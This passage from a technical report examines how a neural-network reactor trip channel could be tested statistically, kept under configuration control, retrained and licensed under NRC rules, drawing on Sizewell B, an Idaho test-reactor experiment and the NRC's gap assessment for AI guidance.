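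In this method, a demand is a whole event, not a single set of four inputs. For example, if a coolant pump stops at full power, the flow falls for several seconds while the channel runs the network repeatedly. The channel fails on that demand if it trips too late or not at all. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails the next time the plant needs a trip.

### The number of tests without a failure

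Suppose the channel fails on a random demand with probability *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For confidence *C*, the tester wants a channel this bad to have at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing everything:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

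| Failure probability to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Claiming a failure probability ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests. The last row corresponds to a real requirement. A 1997 report by STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, quotes a Finnish requirement that a reactor's shutdown function fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence".

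For the neural channel, most of the computing time goes to calculating the correct answers. If the physics calculation takes ten minutes per demand, 100 computers need a little over three days for 46,050 demands.

A good channel can still fail the test. One that fails on 1 demand in 100,000, ten times better than a target of 1 in 10,000, has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 46,050 tests. A developer can reduce that risk by planning from the start to allow one failure. The condition then becomes

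(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*,

which raises the number of tests from 46,050 to about 66,400. The developer can't make this choice after seeing the failure. Someone who plans 46,050 tests, sees one failure and then carries on to 66,400 has given a bad channel a second chance, and its probability of getting through rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

In practice, developers of protection software seldom use this allowance for failures. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) points out that developers correct the software after a failure and retest it from scratch. Retraining a neural network also resets the count of tests to zero.

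### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula depends on four assumptions. The tests must follow the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands the channel will meet. The tests must be independent of one another, the tester must notice every failure, and the component must stay the same during the tests and afterwards. Bishop and Povyakalo take these assumptions from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. EDF Energy (2024), which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, gives a similar set in a presentation on statistical testing.

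It is fairly easy to make the tests independent. A protection system normally resets after a trip, so every test can start from the same state. The invented network has no memory, although the tester would have to clear any filters upstream. A more likely mistake is to count one test as many. A simulated pump failure might produce 1,000 successive sets of inputs, but they count as only one test because they are closely related.

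Failures are harder to notice in the neural channel than in a conventional one. Bishop and Povyakalo consider the correct response in a nuclear plant relatively easy to determine, because every simulated accident should end in a trip. A tester of the neural channel also has to know when the boiling ratio became low enough to require a trip. The physics code calculates that time, so if the code is too optimistic, a channel that trips too late will pass the test.

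### How a wrong profile misleads

May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, warned that test inputs must occur as often in the tests as they would in service, as well as being ones the plant could have produced.

Suppose a network handles all common demands correctly but fails on 0.5 per cent of the rare ones, such as a pump that seizes at full power. If rare demands are 1 per cent of the total, its probability of failure on demand is

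0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

If they are really 10 per cent, the same network's failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The network has about a 1 in 10 chance of passing 46,050 tests drawn from the first profile. If it passes, the developer would claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, but the channel's actual failure probability in the plant would be five times that limit.

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much such an error can cost. They divide the demands into classes, where class *i* has a share *pᵢ* of the demands in service and received *nᵢ* failure-free tests. The upper limit on the failure probability is then approximately

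largest value of (*pᵢ* ÷ *nᵢ*) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *C*)).

In the example, about 460 of the 46,050 tests are on rare demands. If rare demands turn out to be 10 per cent of all demands in operation, the limit at 99 per cent confidence is (0.10 ÷ 460) × 4.605, or about 10⁻³, which is ten times the original 10⁻⁴.

The remedy takes comparatively few tests. If the developer suspects that the share of rare demands could be as high as 10 per cent, about 4,100 more tests of rare demands (9 per cent of 46,050) keep the limit at 10⁻⁴ whichever share is right. In Bishop and Povyakalo's own example, only 6 of 3,000 tests were on the rarest of five classes. Raising that class's share by ten percentage points multiplied the limit by 40, and 300 extra tests on the class reduced that factor to 2.2.

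### Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

The best-known nuclear case is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk with a computer-based primary protection system. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers subjected the system to 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. By the formula, 5,000 tests without a failure give 99.3 per cent confidence in that figure. The plant also has a secondary protection system that does not use computers, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, so safety did not depend on this claim alone.

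These tests covered more than a single unit but less than the complete system. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, described plans to use a representative set of equipment with a purpose-built test harness. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System*, state that the statistical tests ran on a single hardware division, while the complete system has four divisions with two-out-of-four voting.

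Testing one division can be enough if all four run identical software, and so share its defects, and if none depends on another, for example by taking over its work. Suppose instead that four channels run four different networks, and the developer divides 46,050 tests equally among them. Three channels could share a fault that defeats the vote, and the tests on the fourth would never reveal it. The developer can therefore count only three quarters of the tests, about 34,500.

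Diversity has this disadvantage only when the tester runs the channels separately. If the tester can run all four together, every test counts in full, whatever software the channels contain.

EDF and the reactor supplier AREVA proposed a more ambitious plan for the UK EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C. It included 5,000 tests on the real equipment and potentially 50,000 on a simulator, according to *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, a document from the design assessment by ONR, the British nuclear regulator. Fifty thousand failure-free tests would support a claim that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000, at 99.3 per cent confidence, provided the simulator behaves like the equipment.

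Both British cases rely on other evidence as well as the tests. The UK EPR safety report (EDF Energy, 2012) counts statistical testing as one of the "independent confidence-building measures", which it uses alongside evidence of "production excellence", meaning that the manufacturer developed the software well.

### Ten thousand demands on a test reactor's trip system

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes the most fully documented experiment, which the NRC sponsored. The researchers tested a system that monitors an experimental water loop inside the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system sends a trip signal if at least two of three sensors for the same quantity pass their limit. They tested the whole assembly as a black box, at system level, running the same software version as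 the reactor on a development copy of the hardware with fewer input and output modules.

The operational profile came from the reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, which lists combinations of equipment failures and estimates how often each occurs. The testers drew 10,000 samples from the 200 leading combinations, in proportion to their frequency. The risk assessment leaves out physical details such as how quickly a valve closes, so the testers drew these for each sample from 13 probability models. A thermal-hydraulic code calculated what the sensors would read in each accident. A computer then fed those readings to the system as electrical currents and recorded when the system tripped.

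The system tripped in all 10,000 tests of the final run. Chu and colleagues started by assuming that every failure probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and obtained an average estimate of 1 in 10,000 and a 95 per cent upper limit of 3 in 10,000. The average is a much weaker claim than the limit, because by the formula above, 10,000 failure-free tests rule out a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with only 63 per cent confidence.

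The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Forty-five trips came later than the researchers' time window allowed, and 16 came too early. The researchers traced these to small inaccuracies in the signal-conversion modules, and no late trips remained after they corrected for them. If the 45 late trips had counted as failures, the average estimate would have been 46 times higher. The researchers' explanation is plausible, especially since their window was stricter than the design required. But they had already changed the window and repeated all 10,000 tests after an earlier run whose results they could not explain. That run had also included one suspected failure to trip, which they could not reproduce. In a licence application, a reviewer should expect the developer to settle the definition of failure before testing.

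Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their profile treats a pump trip and a pump seizure as almost equally likely, although trips happen far more often. They assumed full power throughout. They also left out accidents that needed a reactor trip within 0.3 seconds, because the system could not respond that fast. The estimate therefore covers only demands the system could meet, and a complete risk assessment would have to add the excluded accidents.

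### The limits of testing

Much of the scepticism about such numbers goes back to Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a target common in aviation, a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure in testing would take more than a million years to appear on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and correct bugs was also impractical. In one program, the last bug that had to be found to reach the target would alone have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

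This argument applies less strongly to a reactor trip function because demands on it are so rare. Suppose there is one demand a year and the channel fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. It then fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, a rate Butler and Finelli would class as ultrareliable. Yet 46,050 tests can support the claim, since a tester can run the demands one after another without waiting a year between them. Butler and Finelli accept that this works for very slow systems that can be tested quickly, but they had flight controls in mind, which process several inputs a second.

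Their other argument applies fully to neural networks. The probability that two different networks both fail is the product of their individual probabilities only if they fail independently. Tests showing that each fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 therefore don't by themselves establish that both fail on fewer than 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from two networks that learned from the same physics code.

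Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". With Lorenzo Strigini, he made the point in 1993 with a striking calculation. Assume nothing about a system beforehand, and suppose that it has worked for some period without failing. The chance that it will work for another period of the same length is then only about one half. The same holds for demands. After *n* successful tests, the assumption that all failure probabilities are equally likely gives

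(*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1)

as the chance that the next *n* demands will also succeed. For 46,050 tests that is 50 per cent. Anyone who wants to be much more confident than this needs some other reason to trust the system, in addition to the tests.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Conservative Bayesian methods include such reasons in the calculation. Bayesian statistics starts with a probability that expresses what someone believed before the tests and updates it with the results. Nobody can honestly specify a belief about every possible failure probability, so researchers at City, University of London, including Littlewood, ask for only one or two statements of belief and assume the worst about everything else.

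Suppose an assessor has studied the design and the development records and believes with probability θ that the channel never fails on a demand. In the worst case, the rest of the belief sits just above the target *p*, where a channel is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After *n* failure-free tests, the probability that the channel meets the target is at least

θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

For a target of 1 in 10,000, this is how many tests bring that probability to 99 per cent:

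| Belief before the tests that the channel never fails | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 67,900 |
| 50% | about 45,900 |
| 90% | about 24,000 |
| 99% | none |

Strong prior evidence halves the number of tests needed, while weak evidence means the developer needs more tests than under the ordinary formula. The last row is a warning, because an assessor who starts out 99 per cent sure would require no tests at all. A single failure would also refute the belief that the channel never fails, and the guaranteed probability would drop to zero.

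For the conventional trip unit, a θ of 90 per cent could be modest, because a tester can run all its cases. That figure is harder to defend for a network. Assessors have decades of experience of how carefully developed protection software turns out, but no comparable record for trained networks, and a network that only approximates the correct ratio might well have a small region where it fails. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has proposed another way to combine development quality with test and operating data for nuclear software, but the same lack of experience would make it hard to apply to a network.

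### Why held-out accuracy is a different number

Machine-learning developers already test networks on data they kept out of training, but the result is not a reliability estimate, though it is easy to mistake for one. Suppose a network makes the correct trip decision in 9,990 of 10,000 held-out cases, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. If only 500 of the cases required a trip, and all ten mistakes were missed trips, the network missed 2 per cent of the required trips, 20 times its overall error rate.

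Even the 2 per cent is not a probability of failure on demand, which could be higher or lower. The 500 cases have the same mix as the data set, which depends on which calculations or experiments people chose to do, and they may include many neighbouring points from the same accident. Each case also covers only a single moment, and a network that fails to signal a trip at one moment may signal it a tenth of a second later, early enough to protect the fuel.

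The average errors in the critical heat flux benchmark have the same limitation. They are useful for choosing a model, but the measurements do not represent accidents in proportion to their frequency, and no model had to make a trip decision.

A developer can estimate a network's failure probability from test results by using the classes of demand in Bishop and Povyakalo's 2016 formula. Bishop and Povyakalo extend these classes from kinds of accident to regions of a program's input space. The invented network's 625 combinations of inputs are suitable regions, and each demand would belong to the combination in which the channel first has to trip.

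With these regions, the developer does not even need an exact profile. Suppose engineers can show only that no combination accounts for more than 2 per cent of demands. To rule out a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99 per cent confidence, each combination then needs

(0.02 ÷ 0.0001) × 4.605 ≈ 921

failure-free tests, or about 576,000 in total. That is 12.5 times as many as with a known profile, but 100 computers could calculate the correct answers in about 40 days. With many more inputs, the same approach would be out of reach.

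### How far to rely on statistical testing for a network

Statistical testing suits networks better than most of the methods borrowed from conventional software, because nobody has to explain what individual weights or neurons do. One test can cover the sensors' converters, the scaling, the compiled program and the processor, so it can catch mismatches between them that a proof about the network alone would miss. The result is a probability of failure that fits directly into a plant's risk assessment. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that such numbers help to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and that developers who only follow a standard may overlook ways to reduce it. He expects quantification to be practical only in some cases. A small network with no memory is one of the more favourable ones.

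However, this probability is an average over all demands, so it can be low even when the channel has an unacceptable defect. Suppose the channel never trips when a particular valve sticks open, and that this accident accounts for 1 demand in 20,000. The channel then gives no protection against an accident it was built to detect, but its probability of failure on demand is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which meets a target of 1 in 10,000. There is also a 10 per cent chance that none of the 46,050 tests includes the accident. Tests of every combination in the operating domain would probably expose the defect, and so might an attempt to prove that the channel trips in that part of the domain.

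Such hidden defects are a good reason not to accept a reliability figure in place of design analysis. The question hardly arises in the United States, because NRC licensing of digital systems relied on deterministic engineering criteria when Chu and colleagues published their study, and Regulatory Guide 1.171 calls for coverage of the requirements and the structure regardless of the failure probability. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports that researchers there showed how one set of statistical tests can meet both a reliability target and conventional test adequacy criteria.

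Analysis can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a formal proof establishes that the channel trips in time on every demand in regions that account for 80 per cent of demands. Only the other 20 per cent can then contribute to the failure probability, and 9,210 failure-free tests drawn from those demands support the same claim as 46,050 drawn from all of them. This holds only if the 80 per cent figure is right and the proof applies to the program installed in the plant. The developer should therefore still run some tests in the proven regions, where a single failure would show that one of the proof's assumptions was wrong.

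## Test records, independent checking and retraining

A proof or a series of failure-free tests is evidence about only one set of weights, so the records have to identify exactly which network passed. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.169, on configuration management for safety software, traces the duty to keep such records to General Design Criterion 1, which makes the licensee responsible for controlling records of design and testing.

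### What to keep under configuration control

For the conventional trip unit, a developer would control the source code, the compiler version and the test files. For a network, the developer would also need to control the training data and training program, because they determine much of the behavior that a programmer would otherwise specify in code.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
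| Training data and labels (the correct ratio for each case) | An error turns up in some of the physics results, and nobody can tell whether the network learned from them |
| Preprocessing scripts and scaling constants | The plant scales the pressure differently from the training program, so good weights give wrong estimates |
| Random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices | Nobody can repeat the training run or work out which cases the developer held back for testing |
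| Training code, libraries and settings | The developer retrains with new data and can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of a new library |
| Weights | The plant runs a network that nobody tested |
| Deployed binary, with compiler version and options | The tests covered a program with older weights or different rounding |
| Test sets and acceptance limits | Someone removes a failing case or loosens a limit without leaving a trace |
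| Version of the physics code used as the oracle | A change in the correct answers looks like a change in the network |

Keeping all this takes little storage in the invented example. Its 12,500 cases, with four inputs and one label each, take up 250,000 bytes at four bytes per number. The developer can also calculate each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash of the weights in the plant matches the one in the test report, the plant has the weights that passed the tests.

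The NRC also wants test records to include the action taken on each deficiency. For a conventional unit, that entry can identify the corrected line of code. For a network, it should describe any changes to the data or training settings and identify the new weights file, because nobody corrects individual weights.

### Why identical retraining may give different weights

Training with a different seed produces a different network. Even the same seed, data and code may not reproduce the weights exactly, because parallel processors can round differently on each run and training can magnify the difference.

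Suppose a neuron's sum for one training case is 0.00000001 in the first run and −0.00000001 in the second. In the first run the neuron is on, and the program changes one of its weights by 0.005, but in the second run the neuron is off, so that case doesn't change the weight. The difference between the two runs is now 250,000 times as large as before, and thousands of training steps remain.

A developer can avoid this for a small network by training on a single processor core with fixed library versions. An independent person should then repeat the run from the stored records and compare the hashes. A match is strong evidence that the records are complete.

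Faults are harder to investigate when retraining doesn't reproduce the installed network. Suppose engineers suspect that 50 faulty training cases caused an error. If training were repeatable, they could remove those cases, retrain once, and see whether the error disappears. Otherwise, they need several runs with the cases and several without, to distinguish the effect of the cases from ordinary variation between runs. The mismatch doesn't make the installed network unsafe, because anyone can still test its weights.

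### Separating the people who train from the people who test

The NRC requires someone independent of the software's designers to choose or review what the tests must cover. A network's designers include anyone who chooses its training cases, its number of neurons, or when its training stops. None of them should have the final say over the test cases.

The strictest arrangement is to keep the test set hidden from the developers. The testing group derives it from the requirements, keeps it on a computer that the training group can't use, and runs the tests on each weights file it receives. The organisers of the critical heat flux benchmark similarly withheld the answers for the final 560 measurements.

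Keeping the test cases secret conflicts with the duty to analyse and correct failures. If the testers hand over the cases that failed, the trainers will probably add them to the training data, which makes them useless as tests. A reasonable compromise is for the testers to report only the region where the failures occurred, such as flow below 30 per cent with heat flux above 90 per cent, and to calculate new test cases there after retraining.

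Separate people don't make the evidence fully independent, however, if both groups take their correct answers from the same physics code.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the network during training. It can easily happen by accident when the cases come from simulated transients, events such as a pump failure in which conditions change over several seconds.

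Suppose a developer simulates 200 transients and saves 50 time steps from each, giving 10,000 cases. A script randomly assigns 80 per cent of the cases to training and the rest to testing. The chance that all 50 steps of a transient land in training is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so every transient almost certainly has steps in both sets. A test case with a flow of 62.0 per cent might have neighbours in the training data at 62.4 and 61.6 per cent, from the same pump failure a fraction of a second earlier and later. A network that only interpolates between neighbours will do well on this test, even if it would do badly on a new kind of pump failure.

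The remedy is to assign each whole transient to one set or the other. Closely related transients should also stay in the same set, because two pump failures that start at 100 and 99 per cent power, for example, are nearly identical. The test set then contains about 40 transients, which the developer should count as 40 tests, not 2,000.

An independent checker can look for leakage in several ways:

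- search both sets for duplicates and for cases with the same transient number;
- measure the distance from each test case to the nearest training case, and investigate any that are suspiciously close;
- train one network with a random split and another with whole transients kept apart, and compare their test errors.

If the error is 0.04 with the random split and 0.11 when whole transients are held out for testing, most of the apparent accuracy came from neighbouring time steps. The checker should also confirm that the developer calculated the scaling constants without using the test data.

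### Using the same test set too often

A test set can also lose its value without any of its cases leaking. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each of which meets its error limits in 95 per cent of all possible cases. On a test set of 1,000 cases, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the networks' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3 per cent on average. If the developer picks that network and reports its score, the score will overstate its performance by about 1.3 points on average. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases, so the overstatement would usually be smaller.

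*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested for this effect. Researchers had used the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years to choose between models, so Recht's team collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and the team concluded that slightly harder images, not repeated use, had caused most of the drop. The study suggests that reuse does little harm, at least for large test sets, but that small differences in how people collect the data can change scores substantially.

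Repeated attempts are more dangerous when the test is pass or fail. A channel that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of passing 46,050 statistical tests. If the developer submits 20 such networks, each to a fresh set of tests, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Each repeated attempt gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck, even with new test cases, so the records must include every attempt. The developer could set a maximum of 20 attempts in advance and require about 76,000 failure-free tests each time, which keeps the total chance of accepting a bad network below 1 per cent. Choosing between networks on a separate validation set and submitting only the best one takes less testing.

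### Why one changed weight can affect every output

When programmers correct one unit of a conventional system, they rerun all of that unit's tests and those of the units that use its output. They often don't need to retest the other units, because a new line in the pressure filter can't affect a unit that never receives the filter's result.

The network has no internal boundary that confines the effect of a change. Raising the output neuron's bias by 0.05 raises every estimate by 0.05. Changing a first-layer weight affects the estimate wherever the neuron it feeds is on, which could be most of the domain. Retraining usually changes all 369 weights. A developer might add 500 training cases to correct an error at low flow and find that the error at normal flow has grown from 0.08 to 0.12, above its limit.

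**Full retesting** is the simplest response, and it is practical for this network. The correct answers for the 12,500 cases already exist, so only the network has to be rerun, which takes the plant's processor about four seconds. Fresh statistical tests take longer. They need three days of physics calculations on 100 computers, and running 46,050 demands on the real equipment would take 16 days if each lasted 30 seconds.

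**A regression set with a limit on new errors** is more useful when full retesting is impractical. It is meant to catch damage that an overall score would hide. Suppose an early version of the network exceeded its error limits in 100 of 10,000 cases and the retrained version exceeds them in 60, but the early version handled 25 of those 60 correctly. A limit on new errors would block the update until someone had dealt with those 25. A network already in service has passed all its tests, so its limit should be zero. The set should include every case that has exposed a fault, but it can't detect new errors on inputs that fall between its cases.

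**A proof of bounded change** covers those gaps. The developer gives both versions the same inputs, subtracts one estimate from the other, and uses a verifier to prove that the difference never exceeds a limit. In the earlier three-neuron network, for example, the last neuron computes ReLU(2A − B + 0.2), and A can't exceed 1. Raising A's weight from 2 to 2.02 therefore adds at most 0.02 to the sum. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.02 for any input.

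If the old version's estimate is at most 0.07 too high and the two versions differ by at most 0.02, the new estimate is at most 0.09 too high. Any uncertainty about the old version's errors carries over to the new one. The proof that the versions differ little will often fail after retraining from scratch, since two networks that both satisfy the error limits can differ by up to 0.30. It is more likely to succeed if retraining starts from the old weights and makes small adjustments. When retraining is meant to correct a mistake at low flow, the developer can prove that little has changed elsewhere and test the low-flow region in full.

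Full retesting is clearly the best choice for the invented network. The other two methods are useful additions, and they would matter more for a network whose tests take months.

### Freezing the weights in service

Some networks continue to learn while in use. A plant changes over time as sensors drift and operators load new fuel, so a network that adapts might stay accurate longer.

A trip channel is a poor place for a network to keep learning during operation. The network would need the correct boiling ratio, which no sensor measures. It would also learn mostly from normal operation. A channel that saved one case per second would collect about 31.5 million a year, nearly all close to full power and full flow, compared with 12,500 in the original training data. Adjusting the weights to fit the new cases could erase what the network had learned about accidents, and daily operation would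 not reveal the loss.

Continual learning would also make the test records out of date, because they would describe weights that the plant no longer uses. The developer should therefore freeze the weights, and the channel can check their hash regularly to detect corruption. The plant can still record sensor readings for engineers to study. If conditions have moved towards the edge of the operating domain, the developer can retrain the network elsewhere, test the result, and install it during a refuelling outage.

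### Retraining as a design change

Criterion III of Appendix B requires controls on design changes to be commensurate with those on the original design. A retrained network would therefore need an approved reason for the change, controlled versions of the data, independent tests against the same requirements, and a new version number for the weights and everything built from them. A developer couldn't treat new weights as routine maintenance just because the inference code was the same.

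An operating plant then has to determine under 10 CFR 50.59 whether it needs the NRC's approval before installing the new weights. The rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), counts a modification as a change if it affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will accomplish it. New weights for a trip function would almost certainly count as a change.

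The licensee needs a licence amendment if the change affects the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence. Trip setpoints are usually among them, so a retrained network that needed a setpoint of 1.33 in place of 1.30 would probably require an amendment for that reason alone. Otherwise, the licensee applies eight criteria, and meeting any one of them makes an amendment necessary:

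| The change would ... | How a retrained network might do this |
|---|---|
| make an accident more than minimally more frequent | Needless trips disturb the plant more often |
| make an equipment malfunction more than minimally more likely | The network misses more demands |
| make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse | The channel trips later, and more fuel overheats |
| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | The network now fails in conditions that the backup system handles badly |
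| create the possibility of a different type of accident | Unlikely, since the channel can only trip or not trip |
| create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | All four channels miss the same accident, where the safety analysis considered only one failed channel |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The developer changes the lowest boiling ratio that the fuel may reach |
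| depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis | The developer replaces a physics code that the safety analysis also uses |

If none of the criteria applies, the licensee can install the network without prior approval. The licensee must write down why none applies, send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, and keep the record until the licence ends.

In practice, a retrained trip network would probably need approval. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, explains how to apply the rule in its *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). The guidance lists data as an example of a digital modification and warns that replacing one digital component with another may not be an equivalent change. It treats most digital modifications to redundant safety systems as adverse, because a slightly higher chance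 of failure in one channel also makes a common failure slightly more likely. An adverse change must be evaluated against the eight criteria.

For many systems, engineers can then use a qualitative assessment of the design, development process and operating experience to argue that a common cause failure in software is sufficiently unlikely. NEI excludes the reactor protection system's internal logic, including its signal processing, from that approach. This description is based on the February 2020 text; the NRC endorsed the May 2020 version, with additions.

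### Proposed changes to the approval test

The rule may also change. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the large proposal of July 2026, would let licensees use a plant's quantitative risk assessment to judge the first two criteria, on accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions. They would calculate how much a modification raises the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material, and would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth.

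Suppose the network faces one demand a year, retraining raises its failure probability from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and an independent backup fails 1 time in 1,000. The frequency of core damage then rises by 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which is very small. The licensee would still have to consider the other six criteria, and might need an amendment however small the calculated risk, because all four channels could miss the same accident.

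The proposal would also relax the criterion on methods of evaluation, allowing a licensee to change a method without prior approval if it followed a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification that the NRC had approved for that method. This would help a developer replace the physics code, but it would not cover the network in the plant, because the network is equipment and not a method of evaluation.

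These changes were still pending in October 2026, when the NRC finalised a rule on data from demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls that rule the first major change to the reactor regulations under the executive order behind the proposal. According to Patel, the NRC's chairman expected the Commission to review the final version of the July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

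## How a regulator could accept the changed tests

A licensee that wants to install a neural trip function will almost certainly need the NRC's approval, so the agency's reviewers will have to decide whether the changed tests are good enough. Regulatory Guide 1.171 lets applicants justify their own coverage criteria, but for a neural network, reviewers have little to compare that justification with. Since 2023 the NRC has been working out how much of its guidance needs to change.

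### What the gap assessment found

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) did the work under contract, and the NRC published the results in October 2024 as *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*.

SwRI started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, it asked three questions about each guide:

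- Can a licensee use AI for something the guide covers?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow this?
- Does the guide explain well enough how to evaluate it?

SwRI then searched the regulations for conflicts with AI. It found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories:

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person does something AI could do |
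| Special computations | The guide offers too little help with evaluating a calculation that uses AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI may need tests that the programme does not include |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | The guide protects people in a control room that might one day be empty |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people carry out the routine checks |
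| Software for safety-related applications | The guide is adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | The guide expects certified professionals to do work that AI could support |
| Training and human factors | AI may change what operators do and need to learn |

Regulatory Guide 1.171 fits the description of the software category, although Nuclear Engineering International does not name the guides in it. Calling the guide "adequate" is fair in that it leaves room for a better coverage criterion, but generous because a single input can satisfy its usual criteria for a neural network.

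The regulations presented fewer obstacles than the guides. Most of them require a result without specifying whether a person must produce it or which method to use. The exceptions include the rules for modelling emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal, which require physics-based models. A trip network models neither, but the emergency cooling rules would be an obstacle for a developer who wanted to replace that analysis with a neural network.

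*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a presentation for the NRC, lists six recommendations from SwRI. Four call for new guidance on data quality, systematic testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design in safety systems, and testing and documenting computations and predictions. The other two advise the NRC to study the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme with a technology the industry is likely to use.

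Guidance on rare events and fail-safe design would be the most useful of these for a trip function, because every accident the function has to detect is rare. SwRI wants a fail-safe system to recognise inputs very different from its training data, identify anomalous outputs, and stop errors from spreading. The invented channel already trips when an input is outside its operating domain. It could also catch anomalous outputs by tripping if the network produced an impossible estimate, such as a negative ratio.

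### Flexible rules and missing criteria

The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who presented its working group's findings on the gaps, also called the regulations flexible enough to adapt, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Both statements are about whether the rules permit AI, but an applicant also needs to know what evidence would be enough. Dennis notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether a submission is complete.

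The NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, which matters when searching for its newer guidance. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of September 29, 2026. The new term refers to the same technologies, so it could cover a trip network with 369 weights.

### Nine options for new guidance

The working group discussed nine ways to respond to the gaps. In September 2025 it divided them into two groups:

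| Preferred options | Less desirable options |
|---|---|
| A report in the NRC's NUREG technical series | Revising the existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter, which passes research results to other NRC offices | Relying on consensus standards for AI |
| Interim staff guidance, which tells reviewers how to handle an issue for the time being | Keeping the rules and guidance as they are |
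| A desk guide for NRC staff | Starting a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

The group based this division on the known uses of AI in the industry and the maturity of the technology. Revising 71 guides separately would also mean repeatedly answering the same questions about data and testing. The low preference for rulemaking is consistent with the *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Oak Ridge judged that guidance would encourage AI development without adding regulatory uncertainty.

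Consensus standards would be hard for a regulator to rely on. SwRI found no widely accepted standard for AI systems and considered it difficult to derive practical guidance from the existing ones, which typically cover subjects such as ethics and transparency. They would be little help to a tester deciding how many cases to run at low flow.

The group recommended that each part of the NRC choose the type of guidance that suits its work, starting with specific topics such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. This order is sensible because plants are more likely to use AI there first, but a developer of a trip function could wait years for guidance that applies directly.

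### A mock application

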